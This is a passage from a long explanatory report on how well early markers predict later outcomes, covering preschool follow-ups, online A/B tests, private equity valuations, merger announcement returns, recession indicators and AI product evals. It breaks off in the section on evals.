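Only a long follow-up can show whether people's lives improved, but by then the programme may have changed. Project STAR's adult results come from classrooms of the 1980s. The Tennessee results come from children who applied in 2009 and 2010, but the programme is still running and enrolled 17,501 children in 2024–25, at a state cost of $4,886 each (NIEER, 2026). Barnett says Tennessee has worked to raise quality since those children applied and needs a new evaluation. If the state starts an evaluation now, the sixth-grade results will arrive in the mid-2030s.

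Long follow-ups are most useful when they also show which early markers predict later outcomes. In Tennessee, teachers' ratings of work skills signalled problems earlier than test scores did, and in Project STAR similar ratings were associated with the gain in earnings. Two programmes are too few to establish a rule, but evaluators could cheaply collect such ratings in every new study and compare them with later outcomes.

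Good experiments of this kind are hard to start because few parents will let a coin flip decide whether their child goes to preschool. Researchers therefore mostly depend on programmes with more applicants than places, but the control group may attend a similar programme elsewhere. In a study of Boston's preschools, 72 percent of the children who lost the lottery for their first choice went to another of the city's preschools, and only about 3 percent attended none. The study found no difference in third-grade results, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of preschool compared with staying at home.

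The most common way to measure a state preschool's immediate effects is unsuitable for long follow-ups. Researchers compare children who have just finished preschool with slightly younger children who missed the age cutoff and are about to start. A year later the younger children have been to preschool too, so they no longer serve as a comparison group.

Researchers also have personal reasons to stop early. McKenzie notes that an evaluation can take five years even with a short follow-up, and that researchers rarely have longer than that before they come up for tenure, their grants end or the opportunity to influence policy passes. Most evaluations of job programmes and business support measure effects after 12 to 18 months.

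Programmes that get a long follow-up are not typical. Bernard and colleagues note that researchers usually return to a trial when its early effects were significant and seemed likely to last. As with drugs, researchers seldom follow up programmes that showed no early effect. The trials available for testing a surrogate index are also likely to be those where early results predict late results unusually well, so the index may do worse on an ordinary programme.

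Government records make long follow-ups much cheaper. Researchers who visited the mothers in the Pakistani trial after seven years found 585 of the original 903. After a similar time, Tennessee's school database still covered 90 percent of the children without anyone having to look for them, although each group of applicants was missing a year of scores because a switch to a new test had failed. Economists used tax records to study the adult earnings of children from Project STAR and Moving to Opportunity. Researchers could follow up many other finished trials in the same way if someone kept the participants' identities and has permission to link them to government records.

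## Large collections of online experiments

Online companies can track people over time far more cheaply than a school system can, because their own logs record what each user does later. They also run many randomised trials, called A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a product and the rest get another. *Evaluating for the long term*, published in August 2026, draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year.

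Most of these tests last two weeks or less, but companies care about slower outcomes, such as how many people still use the service daily after six months. They therefore judge a change by early behaviour, such as clicks and return visits. At least seven platforms have also run some single-feature tests for three months or more, long enough to compare a change's early and late effects.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

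*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 changes to the algorithms that personalise Netflix for each member. For each change, the paper compared the decision Netflix would have made after 14 days with the one it would have made after 63. The early marker was a simple surrogate index, which used a metric's daily values over the first 14 days to predict the same metric's 63-day average. Practitioners call this an autosurrogate, because the marker is a short-run version of the outcome.

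Launch decisions based on the two-week index agreed with those based on the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time. Agreement was high largely because most changes make no detectable difference, and both decisions are then to launch nothing. The index identified 65 percent of the changes that were significant improvements after 63 days, and 79 percent of the changes it favoured were significant improvements. These figures are consistent with about 96 of every 1,000 changes passing the two-month test. A company using the index would then launch 62 of those and 17 others, while a company that launched nothing would agree with the two-month decision about 90 percent of the time.

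The mistakes were mostly mild. None of the changes that looked good on the index was significantly harmful after two months, but there were fewer than 90 of them, so the true rate of harmful launches could still be a few percent. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements is acceptable, because Netflix would need about 53 percent more tests to make up for them, and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. This is a good argument for using the index to choose among many small changes, but a weaker one for certifying any single change, since about a fifth of the launches would not have passed the longer test.

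The comparison was also easier than predicting a separate later outcome, because the 14 days of data used for the marker make up 22 percent of the 63-day average.

Workshop participants nevertheless agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to improve on. Managers also stop trusting an elaborate index when nobody can explain why it moved. An autosurrogate works less well when the outcome is a rare event, such as a travel booking, or when a company can raise this month's revenue in ways that reduce next year's.

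### How often the effect changes sign

Most participants thought that sign reversals were rare and that the published record exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting stories. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find a single test in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Few reversals would meet that standard, since a small effect can change sign without being significant at either date. *Evaluating for the long term* acknowledges that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare rests on the judgement of experienced people rather than a measured rate.

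Effects more often change in size than in direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7 percent to 2.5 percent.

The known reversals mostly involve a few kinds of change, especially changes to the quality of what users see. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users fewer quality filters. The most important filters were against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After one month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. The evidence is second-hand, since the one-month result comes from a leaked company document and the two-year result from a 2023 book. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how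 much less active the users were after two years.

YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the service at first, but more than the control group after a year.

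A likely explanation is that clicks and viewing time measure how people respond to the item in front of them, while their decision to return depends on whether earlier visits were worthwhile. Microsoft tested this on its search engine, Bing, by deliberately giving some users worse results. Those users worked harder to refine their searches, which a company could easily mistake for enthusiasm, and then gradually came back less often.

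Participants said reversals are also more likely in games that press players hard for money and in some pricing tests. If the list of such areas is roughly complete, a company can run long tests only in those areas and rely on early results elsewhere.

A marker can also stop working when people start to aim for it. One participant described a case where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60 in past tests. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the past tests would be no evidence of whether those users would still be there on day 60. Participants generally thought that a surrogate index works only for experiments of the same kind as those it was learned from, so an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

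### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

Even when an early result has the right sign, it can lead to the wrong decision. From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising and kept each person at the same level throughout. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from almost 35 million listeners. The groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour on average.

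More adverts reduced listening from the start, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. By the final month, each extra advert per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent (confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3). A test lasting a month or two could have found only a third of that, about 0.7 percent. If an extra advert were profitable only when it reduced listening by less than 1 percent, a company relying on the early estimate would add the advert and lose money.

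The choice of marker mattered as well as the timing. About 18 percent of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, so a marker based on hours per active day would have missed most of the decline.

A change's effects on different outcomes can also take different amounts of time to stabilise. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2024), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, report a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. Again, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

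Goli and colleagues also tested whether Pandora had needed the first experiment. Among 18 million listeners whose advertising had not been changed, they compared those who happened to hear more adverts with those who heard fewer. They estimated that listening fell by 3.5 percent per extra advert. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening raised the estimate to 6.3 percent. A more sophisticated method, using differences in advertisers' demand across cities and age groups, gave 11.5 percent. Each refinement moved the estimate further from the experimental result of 2.1 percent.

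One probable reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert. Heavy listeners use up the adverts available to them and then hear fewer per hour, so heavy listening causes light advertising as well as the reverse. The observational methods also suggested that more adverts put people off subscribing, but in the experiment each extra advert per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription by 0.14 percentage points.

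These methods estimated the effect of adverts and did not build a surrogate index, but companies often build an index from the same kind of records. Heavy users differ from light users in ways that logs don't record, such as how much free time they have. Workshop participants therefore preferred to learn the link between marker and outcome from past experiments when they had enough of them.

The Pandora experiment also shows a limit of the ordinary surrogate index. The index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as a job-training course, but Pandora's listeners went on hearing the extra adverts. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method for treatments that continue. The adapted method estimates how users' behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next, then repeats that step to project the effect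 forward. In two experiments on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8 percent compared with two simpler forecasting methods. The method works only if users' recent behaviour captures everything about their earlier treatment that will matter later.

### A strong link between effects that do not exist

When a company plots past tests' effects on a marker against their effects on the outcome, chance differences between groups can make the two correlate even if no treatment works. Researchers who pool cancer trials have the same problem. Statisticians call it correlated measurement error, and it is most serious when the true effects are small.

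Suppose a service has 100 keen users and 100 casual users. The keen users each click 10 times a week, and 90 percent of them will renew their subscriptions. The casual users each click twice a week, and 50 percent of them will renew. The company randomly divides the 200 users into two groups of 100 and gives both the same product, so the true effect on clicks and renewals is zero. But the groups will rarely contain equal numbers of keen users. The table shows three random divisions, leaving out all other chance variation.

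| Keen users in group A | Keen users in group B | Difference in weekly clicks per user | Difference in renewals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | +0.80 | +4.0 |
| 52 | 48 | +0.32 | +1.6 |
| 46 | 54 | −0.64 | −3.2 |

In every case, one extra click goes with five extra points of renewals. Hundreds of these reshuffles would produce a nearly perfect straight line, even though the company has changed nothing. If the company then moved a button so that people pressed it by accident once a week, the line would predict a five-point rise in renewals.

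Running more tests does not solve the problem. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that, on average,

covariance of the measured effects = covariance of the true effects + (4 / n) × covariance of the two metrics among users

where n is the number of users in each test. The number of tests does not appear in the last term, so ten thousand small tests would give a very precise estimate of the wrong relationship. Larger tests do reduce the error.

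Another remedy is to split each test's users randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on the marker in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. A real effect appears in both halves, but a chance surplus of keen users in one doesn't affect the measurement in the other. Companies can also estimate the error term and subtract it.

Subtracting the error gives a better estimate of how strongly the true effects are related, but can make the best marker harder to choose. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) gives an example with two markers. Marker A has a true covariance with the outcome of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, and marker B has 0.8 and 0.4. Before correction the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, so A leads by 0.8. After a perfect correction, A leads by only 0.2. The random variation from test to test is as large as before, so the company would need 16 times as many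 tests to rank the two markers equally reliably.

In 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, Provenzano found that markers closely tied to the outcome among customers also tended to have treatment effects that tracked it. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ranked a pair of markers correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the most thorough correction. The result may not hold elsewhere. On a platform where clickbait raises clicks but lowers sales, for example, the shared error would favour the wrong marker.

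The Zalando data also show that a large collection of experiments can contain little information. Only about a tenth of the variation in the measured effects on the outcome was real, and for a typical marker the 262 experiments gave about as much information as ten. When Provenzano used the same customers to make each decision and to score it, the apparent benefit of choosing a marker by the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562. The Netflix comparison also measured the marker and the outcome on the same people, so its agreement rate is probably somewhat too high.

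### When some of the outcomes have arrived

Users usually join a test over several weeks, so when a company makes its decision, it may already know the final outcome for those who joined first. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compares seven ways of using this information in eleven kinds of simulated experiment, several with realistic flaws.

The surrogate index treats its predictions as correct. A more cautious method, called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference"), starts from the known outcomes and uses predictions only to refine the estimate:

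estimate = effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

The number λ sets the weight given to the predictions. Any systematic error in the predictions appears in both parts of the bracket, so it cancels on average.

When the marker was valid and a fifth of the outcomes had arrived, the index's typical error was about a third of the error from using the known outcomes alone, while the error of PPI++ was about three quarters of it. But when part of the treatment's effect did not act through the marker, the index's confidence intervals became unreliable, while those of PPI++ generally remained reliable.

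Chen found that checking the index against the safer method, and switching to the safer method if the two disagree, often fails. In one simulated design with 10,000 users, the index's confidence intervals were unreliable and the check usually missed the problem when 9 to 37 percent of the effect bypassed the marker. With 100,000 users, the same happened at 3 to 16 percent. A larger sample makes smaller violations detectable, but it also narrows the confidence interval, so a smaller bias is enough to push the true value outside it.

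Chen found a similar result with real data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, repeatedly hiding some of the outcomes at random. The index was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval contained the right answer only 7 percent of the time. The check flagged a problem in 11 percent of these trials, though it did detect the problem in an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million users.

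PPI++ requires the users whose outcomes are known to resemble the rest, which may not be true if the first people to join respond differently. Its intervals can also be unreliable when outcomes are rare. In one sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, the 95 percent interval contained the right answer 85 percent of the time. PPI++ also can't correct the predictions if no outcomes have arrived yet, as when results take years and everyone joined recently.

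Sometimes the outcome has been measured for everyone but is too noisy to be conclusive. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends taking a weighted average of the effects on the marker and the outcome. The outcome should get more weight in larger tests, and the marker should get more weight if it has predicted the outcome well in past experiments. A company should therefore run many small tests if its marker is good, and fewer, larger tests if its marker is poor.

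### Which tests run long, and what they measure

The tests that companies keep running are atypical. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, especially if the test is going badly. Companies also reserve most of their long comparison groups for their most important changes. The long-run evidence therefore covers successes better than failures, and a marker that predicts modest gains accurately may be worse at predicting serious harm. The Netflix study has a similar limitation because it could include only tests that ran for at least 63 days.

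Sixty-three days is also a short time for measuring long-term effects. Pandora's effect was still growing at that point, and a two-month study could not have found what Facebook found after two years. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users, because someone who visits once every few months may not visit during the test. But products change over several years, so a long test may end up measuring a different product from the one it started with.

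The final outcome in most of these studies is continued use or revenue, which may differ from what is good for users. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. They also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, which found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be ones users called "bad for the world". If the aim is to benefit users, continued use is itself an early marker, and these experiments have not established how well it predicts that benefit.

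## Investment and economic records

Private equity investors often have to commit money for a decade before they know how their last commitment turned out. Buyout funds, which buy established companies, and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in start-ups, usually take ten years or more to sell everything and return the cash. Investors have many early markers in the meantime, and economists have compared several of them with later results.

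### The interim return of an unfinished fund

A fund's manager spends the first few years buying companies and the rest selling them. Unsold companies usually have no market price, so investors rely on the manager's quarterly interim valuation, also called the net asset value.

Investors usually turn the valuation into an internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly growth rate that links what they paid in to what they got back. It is the rate r that solves:

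sum over all years t of (cash received in year t − cash paid in) / (1 + r)^t = 0

The internal rate of return (IRR) of an unfinished fund is calculated as if investors received its current valuation in cash today. Suppose investors paid in $100 million four years ago and the fund has sold nothing. If the manager values the companies at $150 million, the IRR is 10.7 percent. A valuation of $165 million, a tenth higher, gives 13.3 percent. If the companies eventually sell for $200 million in year ten, the final IRR is 7.2 percent, lower than either interim figure even though the companies kept gaining value.

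An early sale can also inflate the IRR for years. A fund that turns $100 million into $150 million has an IRR of 4.1 percent if it pays everything out in year ten. If it pays out $100 million after one year and the other $50 million in year ten, the IRR is 14.6 percent, although the total is the same. Across 3,915 private equity funds, the average gap between the reported IRR and the return implied by the ratio of cash out to cash in was more than half the size of the IRR. Managers with large gaps found it easier to raise money afterwards, but their later performance was worse.

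Since good and bad years affect all funds, investors rank each fund against others that started in the same year. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates found that most funds take at least six years to settle into their final quartile. Managers typically raise their next fund three to five years after the current one, so investors have to decide whether to invest in it while the current fund's rank is still changing.

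Investors choose fund managers largely on their record. Among buyout funds, a manager's final result on one fund helps predict the result of the next, but the interim result investors see when the manager asks for new money predicts little or nothing. One reason is that interim and final results are only moderately correlated. Managers also avoid raising money when their interim results are poor, so the figures investors see are mostly good. In venture capital, interim results have been a better guide.

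### Valuations while managers raise money

A manager who wants to raise a new fund has a motive to value the current one generously. Barber and Yasuda (2017), in *Interim fund performance and fundraising in private equity*, looked for signs that managers act on this motive, using cash flows and valuations for more than 800 funds raised between 1993 and 2009. A higher interim rank made a manager more likely to raise another fund and made that fund larger. The effect was greatest for managers who had already sold companies at a profit and for those without an established reputation.

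Funds' ranks tended to peak around the time their managers were raising money. Barber and Yasuda found evidence that managers sold some good companies before approaching investors, and that they managed the valuations of companies they had not yet sold. Either strategy could produce the peak. The peaks were highest among funds that had sold a large share of their holdings, whose ranks were supported by cash from those sales.

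A fund's performance rank can peak around fundraising without anyone having inflated a valuation. If managers wait to raise money until their current fund ranks well, its rank will on average fall afterwards, because a fund at its best rank has more room to fall than to rise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (2019) describes a study that examined individual deals and found no inflated valuations. The peaks came from strong early deals, which had gained value well before fundraising, and weak later ones, which lost value mostly after it. Managers seem to hurry to invest their remaining money before they ask for more, and the hurried deals do worse. If so, stricter valuation rules would not remove the peak.

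Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, found that some underperforming managers inflated their reported returns while raising money, but those managers were less likely to raise a next fund. Top-performing funds appeared to understate their valuations, perhaps to avoid later write-downs that would make an honest manager look dishonest.

Brown and colleagues conclude that investors can recognize the manipulation. The evidence is suggestive, but these managers were underperforming anyway, and investors may have turned them down for that reason without noticing the inflated figures. The 3,915-fund comparison also suggests that some investors are easier to impress, because they rewarded high IRRs that came from the timing of payments. Even an honest interim valuation is at best a prognostic marker, because raising it does not change the price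 at which the companies will eventually sell.

### Start-up valuations from the latest round

A start-up typically sells new shares every year or two, and investors treat each follow-on funding round as a sign of progress. Each round also produces the "post-money valuation" that newspapers report, which is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares. According to *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Tuck School of Business, 2018), most successful start-ups used to go public within three to eight years of their first venture funding, but many now stay private for much longer. Investors therefore rely on the latest round for longer.

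Though it seems more trustworthy than a manager's estimate, the price outside investors pay for new shares can overstate a company's value, because those shares often carry rights that older shares lack. Suppose a company with 90 million shares sells 10 million new ones at $10 each and promises the new investors their money back before anyone else gets paid. Its post-money valuation, which prices all 100 million shares at $10, is $1 billion. If the older shares are worth only $6.40 each because they lack that promise, the company is worth $676 million, and the post-money valuation is 48 percent too high.

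Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, estimated the same average overstatement for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and used a model to value the classes separately. Fourteen companies had reported valuations more than double their estimated value. Of the 135 companies, 14 percent had guaranteed recent investors a minimum return if the company went public, and 32 percent had put them ahead of all other investors (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2019). Once the model accounted for such terms, 65 companies had estimated values below $1 billion.

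Because the percentage by which companies are overvalued varies a great deal, headline valuations can rank them incorrectly. A company can also raise its headline valuation by offering investors better guarantees, so a rise between funding rounds doesn't necessarily mean that its prospects have improved. However, Gornall and Strebulaev's "fair value" comes from a model, and they did not test whether it predicts what investors eventually receive better than the headline valuation does.

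### Share prices as a verdict on acquisitions

When one listed company announces that it will buy another, traders react within minutes, whereas the results of the purchase take years. Economists have long used the buyer's share price as an early verdict. They first estimate how the shares usually move with the market, then count only the unexpected part:

abnormal return on a day = actual return − (α + β × market return)

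Here α is the buyer's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and β is how strongly its shares follow the market. The cumulative abnormal return, or announcement return, is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement. In leading finance journals, 92 percent of the articles that measured the value created by acquisitions used this measure.

Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, compared announcement returns (the change in the buyer's share price when a deal is announced) with later results for more than 47,000 acquisitions by US companies between 1980 and 2018. One result was whether the buyer wrote down goodwill within five years, in effect admitting that the target was no longer worth the price. Another was the buyer's profit relative to its assets over three and six years,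 compared with its industry and its own past. Announcement returns had no meaningful correlation with either. Deals with higher announcement returns were only very slightly more likely to be completed.

A model using facts known when a deal was announced, such as its relative size and whether the buyer paid in cash or shares, predicted acquisition outcomes reasonably well. When Ben-David and colleagues sorted buyers by the model's predictions, the top 30 percent earned 7.9 to 10.7 percent more over the next five years than the bottom 30 percent. Sorting by announcement return gave a difference of only 0.8 to 2.8 percent.

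Ben-David and his colleagues argue that when a company announces an acquisition, the change in its share price mostly reflects news about the buyer. For instance, a company may make an acquisition because its own research has failed, so the announcement also tells investors about its existing business. Ben-David cites Microsoft, whose shares rose 2.25 percent when it bought the security firm CyberX for $160 million. If that rise measured the value of the deal, the purchase created $33.5 billion.

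Announcement returns can be a poor measure of a deal's value when the deal is small relative to the buyer. Suppose buyers worth $100 billion make $1 billion acquisitions whose value to them typically varies by about $200 million, or 0.2 percent of the buyer's worth. If unrelated news typically moves the buyer's share price by 2 percent, the deal's value accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in announcement returns.

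Write-downs and accounting profits are crude measures of success, and errors in them would weaken any correlation. Such errors can't be the whole explanation, because the simple model predicted the same measures. But the model may have had an unfair advantage if some kinds of deal lead to write-downs for accounting reasons. The five-year share returns help address this concern because they don't depend on accounting rules.

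Another objection is that news of a merger often leaks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Merger Gains* (2021) describes a method for adding back the gains that reach the share price before the announcement. Ben-David and colleagues examined deals that investors had probably anticipated and found that these did not explain the missing correlation.

Economists who still use announcement returns mostly use them for averages. *Beyond the shareholders* (Golubov, 2025) reports broad agreement that mergers raise the combined value of the two companies, by 1.8 percent in one recent large sample. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns*, by Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, also uses a framework that links announcement returns to the gains from merging. This is partly compatible with the negative result. The average can be right even when the individual figures are useless, provided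 that good and bad news about buyers cancels out over thousands of deals. It may not cancel out, because companies choose when to make acquisitions. Golubov also points out that shareholders may gain at the expense of workers or customers, which the share price would not reveal.

An average that is reliable across many deals is of little help to a board deciding whether to complete a particular one. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that completing the deals traders liked and dropping those they disliked was associated with five-year returns about 5 percent lower than doing the opposite. Deals were not completed at random, so this is not a clean estimate of the effect of following the market. Earlier studies that were more favourable to announcement returns used very small samples. One covered 42 large acquisitions, and another compared 37 purchases that the buyer later sold at a loss with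 71 it sold at a gain. Critics have had little time to respond to the final version of Ben-David and colleagues' paper, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2026.

### The leading index and the yield curve

Recession forecasters have a longer record to learn from, but far fewer cases. The Conference Board, a US business research group, combines ten monthly series into its Leading Economic Index. The release *Conference Board LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX SEPTEMBER 2025* lists eight: consumer expectations, a survey of new orders, manufacturers' orders for consumer goods, manufacturers' orders for equipment, new claims for unemployment benefit, share prices, a credit index and the yield curve. The other two are building permits and the average working week in manufacturing.

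Each month the Conference Board takes the change in each series, scales it by how much that series usually varies, and adds the results, so that volatile share prices don't dominate the index. It treats the index as signalling a recession when the index has been falling at a yearly rate of more than about 4 percent for six months and the decline is widespread among the components.

The yield curve is the best-known component. The US government normally pays a higher interest rate to borrow for ten years than for two years or three months. When investors expect rates to fall, the long-term rate can drop below the short-term one, which is called an inverted yield curve. Investors often expect rates to fall because they expect a recession, and the central bank would respond to one by cutting rates.

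The yield curve inverted in July 2022 by the two-year measure and in October by the three-month measure. According to NBC Los Angeles, inversions had been wrong only once, in the mid-1960s, and had preceded every recession since. The Canadian bank BMO, using the two-year measure and excluding the 2020 pandemic recession, counted no missed recessions and one earlier false alarm, a barely visible inversion in 1998.

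Like the inverted yield curve, the Conference Board's leading index signaled a recession, falling almost every month from early 2022 to early 2024. The two signals were not fully independent, because the yield curve is part of the index. The Conference Board forecast a recession starting around the end of 2022, pushed back the date several times and then dropped the forecast. The economy kept growing, and in 2024 BMO judged the inversion a false positive.

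Economists have offered several explanations. At Goldman Sachs, Praveen Korapaty and William Marshall argued that long-term rates were low because investors expected a return to the slow growth and low rates of the 2010s, not mainly because they feared a recession. For the leading index, a simpler explanation may be its emphasis on manufacturing, which supplies four of the ten components. Industrial production fell by 0.4 percent in the 23 months after September 2022, on BMO's figures. Since most Americans work in services, the index may have correctly signaled a decline in manufacturing without being a good guide to the whole economy.

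In a March 2022 note, Federal Reserve economists had already objected to commentators' inordinate attention to the usual measure, the gap between ten-year and two-year rates. They preferred to compare the current three-month rate with the rate investors expected eighteen months later. That measure also turned negative before the end of the year, and no recession followed.

One false alarm is weak evidence against a signal that was never certain. In mid-2024 the New York Federal Reserve's yield-curve model still put the chance of a recession by June 2025 at about 56 percent, and the chance of no recession, which is what happened, at about 44 percent. The signal's earlier successes were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the US has had only eight recessions since the mid-1960s. Even a signal that had preceded all eight could, within the usual margin of error, miss almost a third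 of recessions in the long run. A forecaster told NBC Los Angeles that being wrong so far "doesn't mean it's going to be wrong forever". Defenders of the signal can keep saying this because a recession forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong.

The published history of the leading index differs from the figures forecasters saw at the time. The Conference Board periodically recomputes the entire history of its indexes, according to its *LEI for the United Kingdom Declined in October*. It says the revisions do not change the cyclical pattern, but a fair test of an early warning would use the figures available when the warning was issued.

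In mid-2025 the index triggered its recession signal again, although the Conference Board said it expected only a slowdown. The index was still falling by January 2026, but seven of its ten components had improved over six months, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *The Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Falls Slightly* (2026). The Conference Board (2026) attributed a small rise in May entirely to financial components, mainly share prices and the interest rate spread. The Conference Board reported that the index slipped in August. It was flat in September and slipped again in October, according to BFM Bourse's *USA : Les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre*.

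Output grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) adds that employment had been weaker than output and that consumer spending had barely changed for two months, so the index may have detected real weakness. Few forecasters now treat either signal as sufficient. U.S. Bank's *Recession indicators* (2026) concludes that normally reliable indicators have recently given false signals and recommends following a wider range of indicators.

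### Executives who manage to the marker

Shareholders watch quarterly earnings more closely than any other early marker, and executives know this. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. They found 78 percent would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. Most of these would accept only a small sacrifice, but about a quarter of all respondents would accept a moderate one, and 2 percent a large one.

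Eighty percent of the executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance if their company was about to miss an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project, even if that made the company somewhat less valuable. According to the published article (2005), they would rather take such steps than use the discretion that accounting rules allow. Shareholders can't undo the damage from postponed maintenance by correcting the figures, because it affects the business itself, while an accounting adjustment changes only reported earnings, at least at first.

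These survey answers don't measure how much value companies actually lose. Executives may have overstated their willingness to sacrifice value, or understated it because the admission is embarrassing. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012) reports a later survey of 169 finance chiefs, who estimated that about 20 percent of firms manage their earnings. That figure is much lower, but it covers firms that misrepresent their results rather than firms that would sacrifice value. Rajgopal says in the Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* that finance chiefs dislike the system but risk losing their jobs if they don't go along with it.

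### No control group

Investors and economic forecasters have nothing like the comparison group in a drug trial. A company's profits may fall after it buys another company and still be higher than they would have been without the acquisition. A fund may do well because its manager chose good companies or because share prices rose across the market.

People also act on these markers, which changes the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A start-up with a high valuation finds it easier to hire good staff and raise more money, so it may succeed partly because investors thought it would. That would make valuations look like better predictors than they are. A recession warning can have the opposite effect. Companies that expect a downturn may borrow less and build up cash, which would make the downturn milder or prevent it, and the warning would then be counted as a false alarm. The Federal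 Reserve does not seem to have headed off a recession this time by cutting interest rates early, since it kept raising them until July 2023, but nobody can tell how much caution in the private sector helped.

The indicators also influence prices. Investors who read that the leading index has fallen may sell shares, and share prices are part of the next month's index. A fall in listed share prices can lower a fund's valuations of unlisted companies whose business hasn't changed, because managers often value them by comparison with listed ones.

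Economists can sometimes find a substitute for a control group. Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters compared the winners and losers of takeover contests in which two companies bid for the same target and either could plausibly have won. The two groups' shares had moved closely together before the contest, but the winners' shares did 24 percent worse over the following three years. Announcement returns had not predicted this gap. The comparison is far more convincing than a buyer's results on their own. However, one would expect the winner of a bidding war to overpay, so the result may not apply to single-bidder acquisitions, which are much more common.

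## Tests of whether AI evaluation scores predict later results

Companies that build products on AI models often have a control group, which investors lack. Suppose a company wants to reword the instructions for a customer support assistant that runs on a large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. It can score the old and new versions on the same saved questions, a test developers call an eval. It can also run an A/B test on live customers and wait to see whether their problems stay solved. The eval score is the early marker, and a company that has tested many changes both ways can check how well eval scores predict A/B test results.

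### Ship, kill or test

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats each change to an AI product like a clinical trial. Teams usually validate an eval by checking whether its scores agree with human ratings of the same answers. Schultzberg argues that this is not enough and that teams need trial-level surrogacy, which here means that a change's effect on the eval predicts its effect on users.

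Under his rule, the company ships a change without a live test if the eval gain is large enough that the chance of no benefit to users is at most some limit, such as 10 percent. It drops the change if the chance of any benefit is at most 10 percent. It runs A/B tests on everything in between.

His running example is a support assistant. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who do not come back within seven days. He assumes that the true effects of past changes have a standard deviation of 2 points on the eval and 0.3 points on this outcome, with a true R-squared of 0.6.

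The company never sees the true effects. The eval uses a limited number of questions, so each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. This noise makes the measured effects vary more without making them more closely related:

apparent R-squared = 0.6 × 2² / (2² + 1²) × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that stopped there might throw away a useful eval. Because it knows roughly how noisy its measurements are, it can subtract the noise from the measured variation and recover an estimate close to 0.6. It can then predict the effect of a new change:

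predicted gain in solved problems = 0.05 + 0.093 × (eval gain − 0.5)

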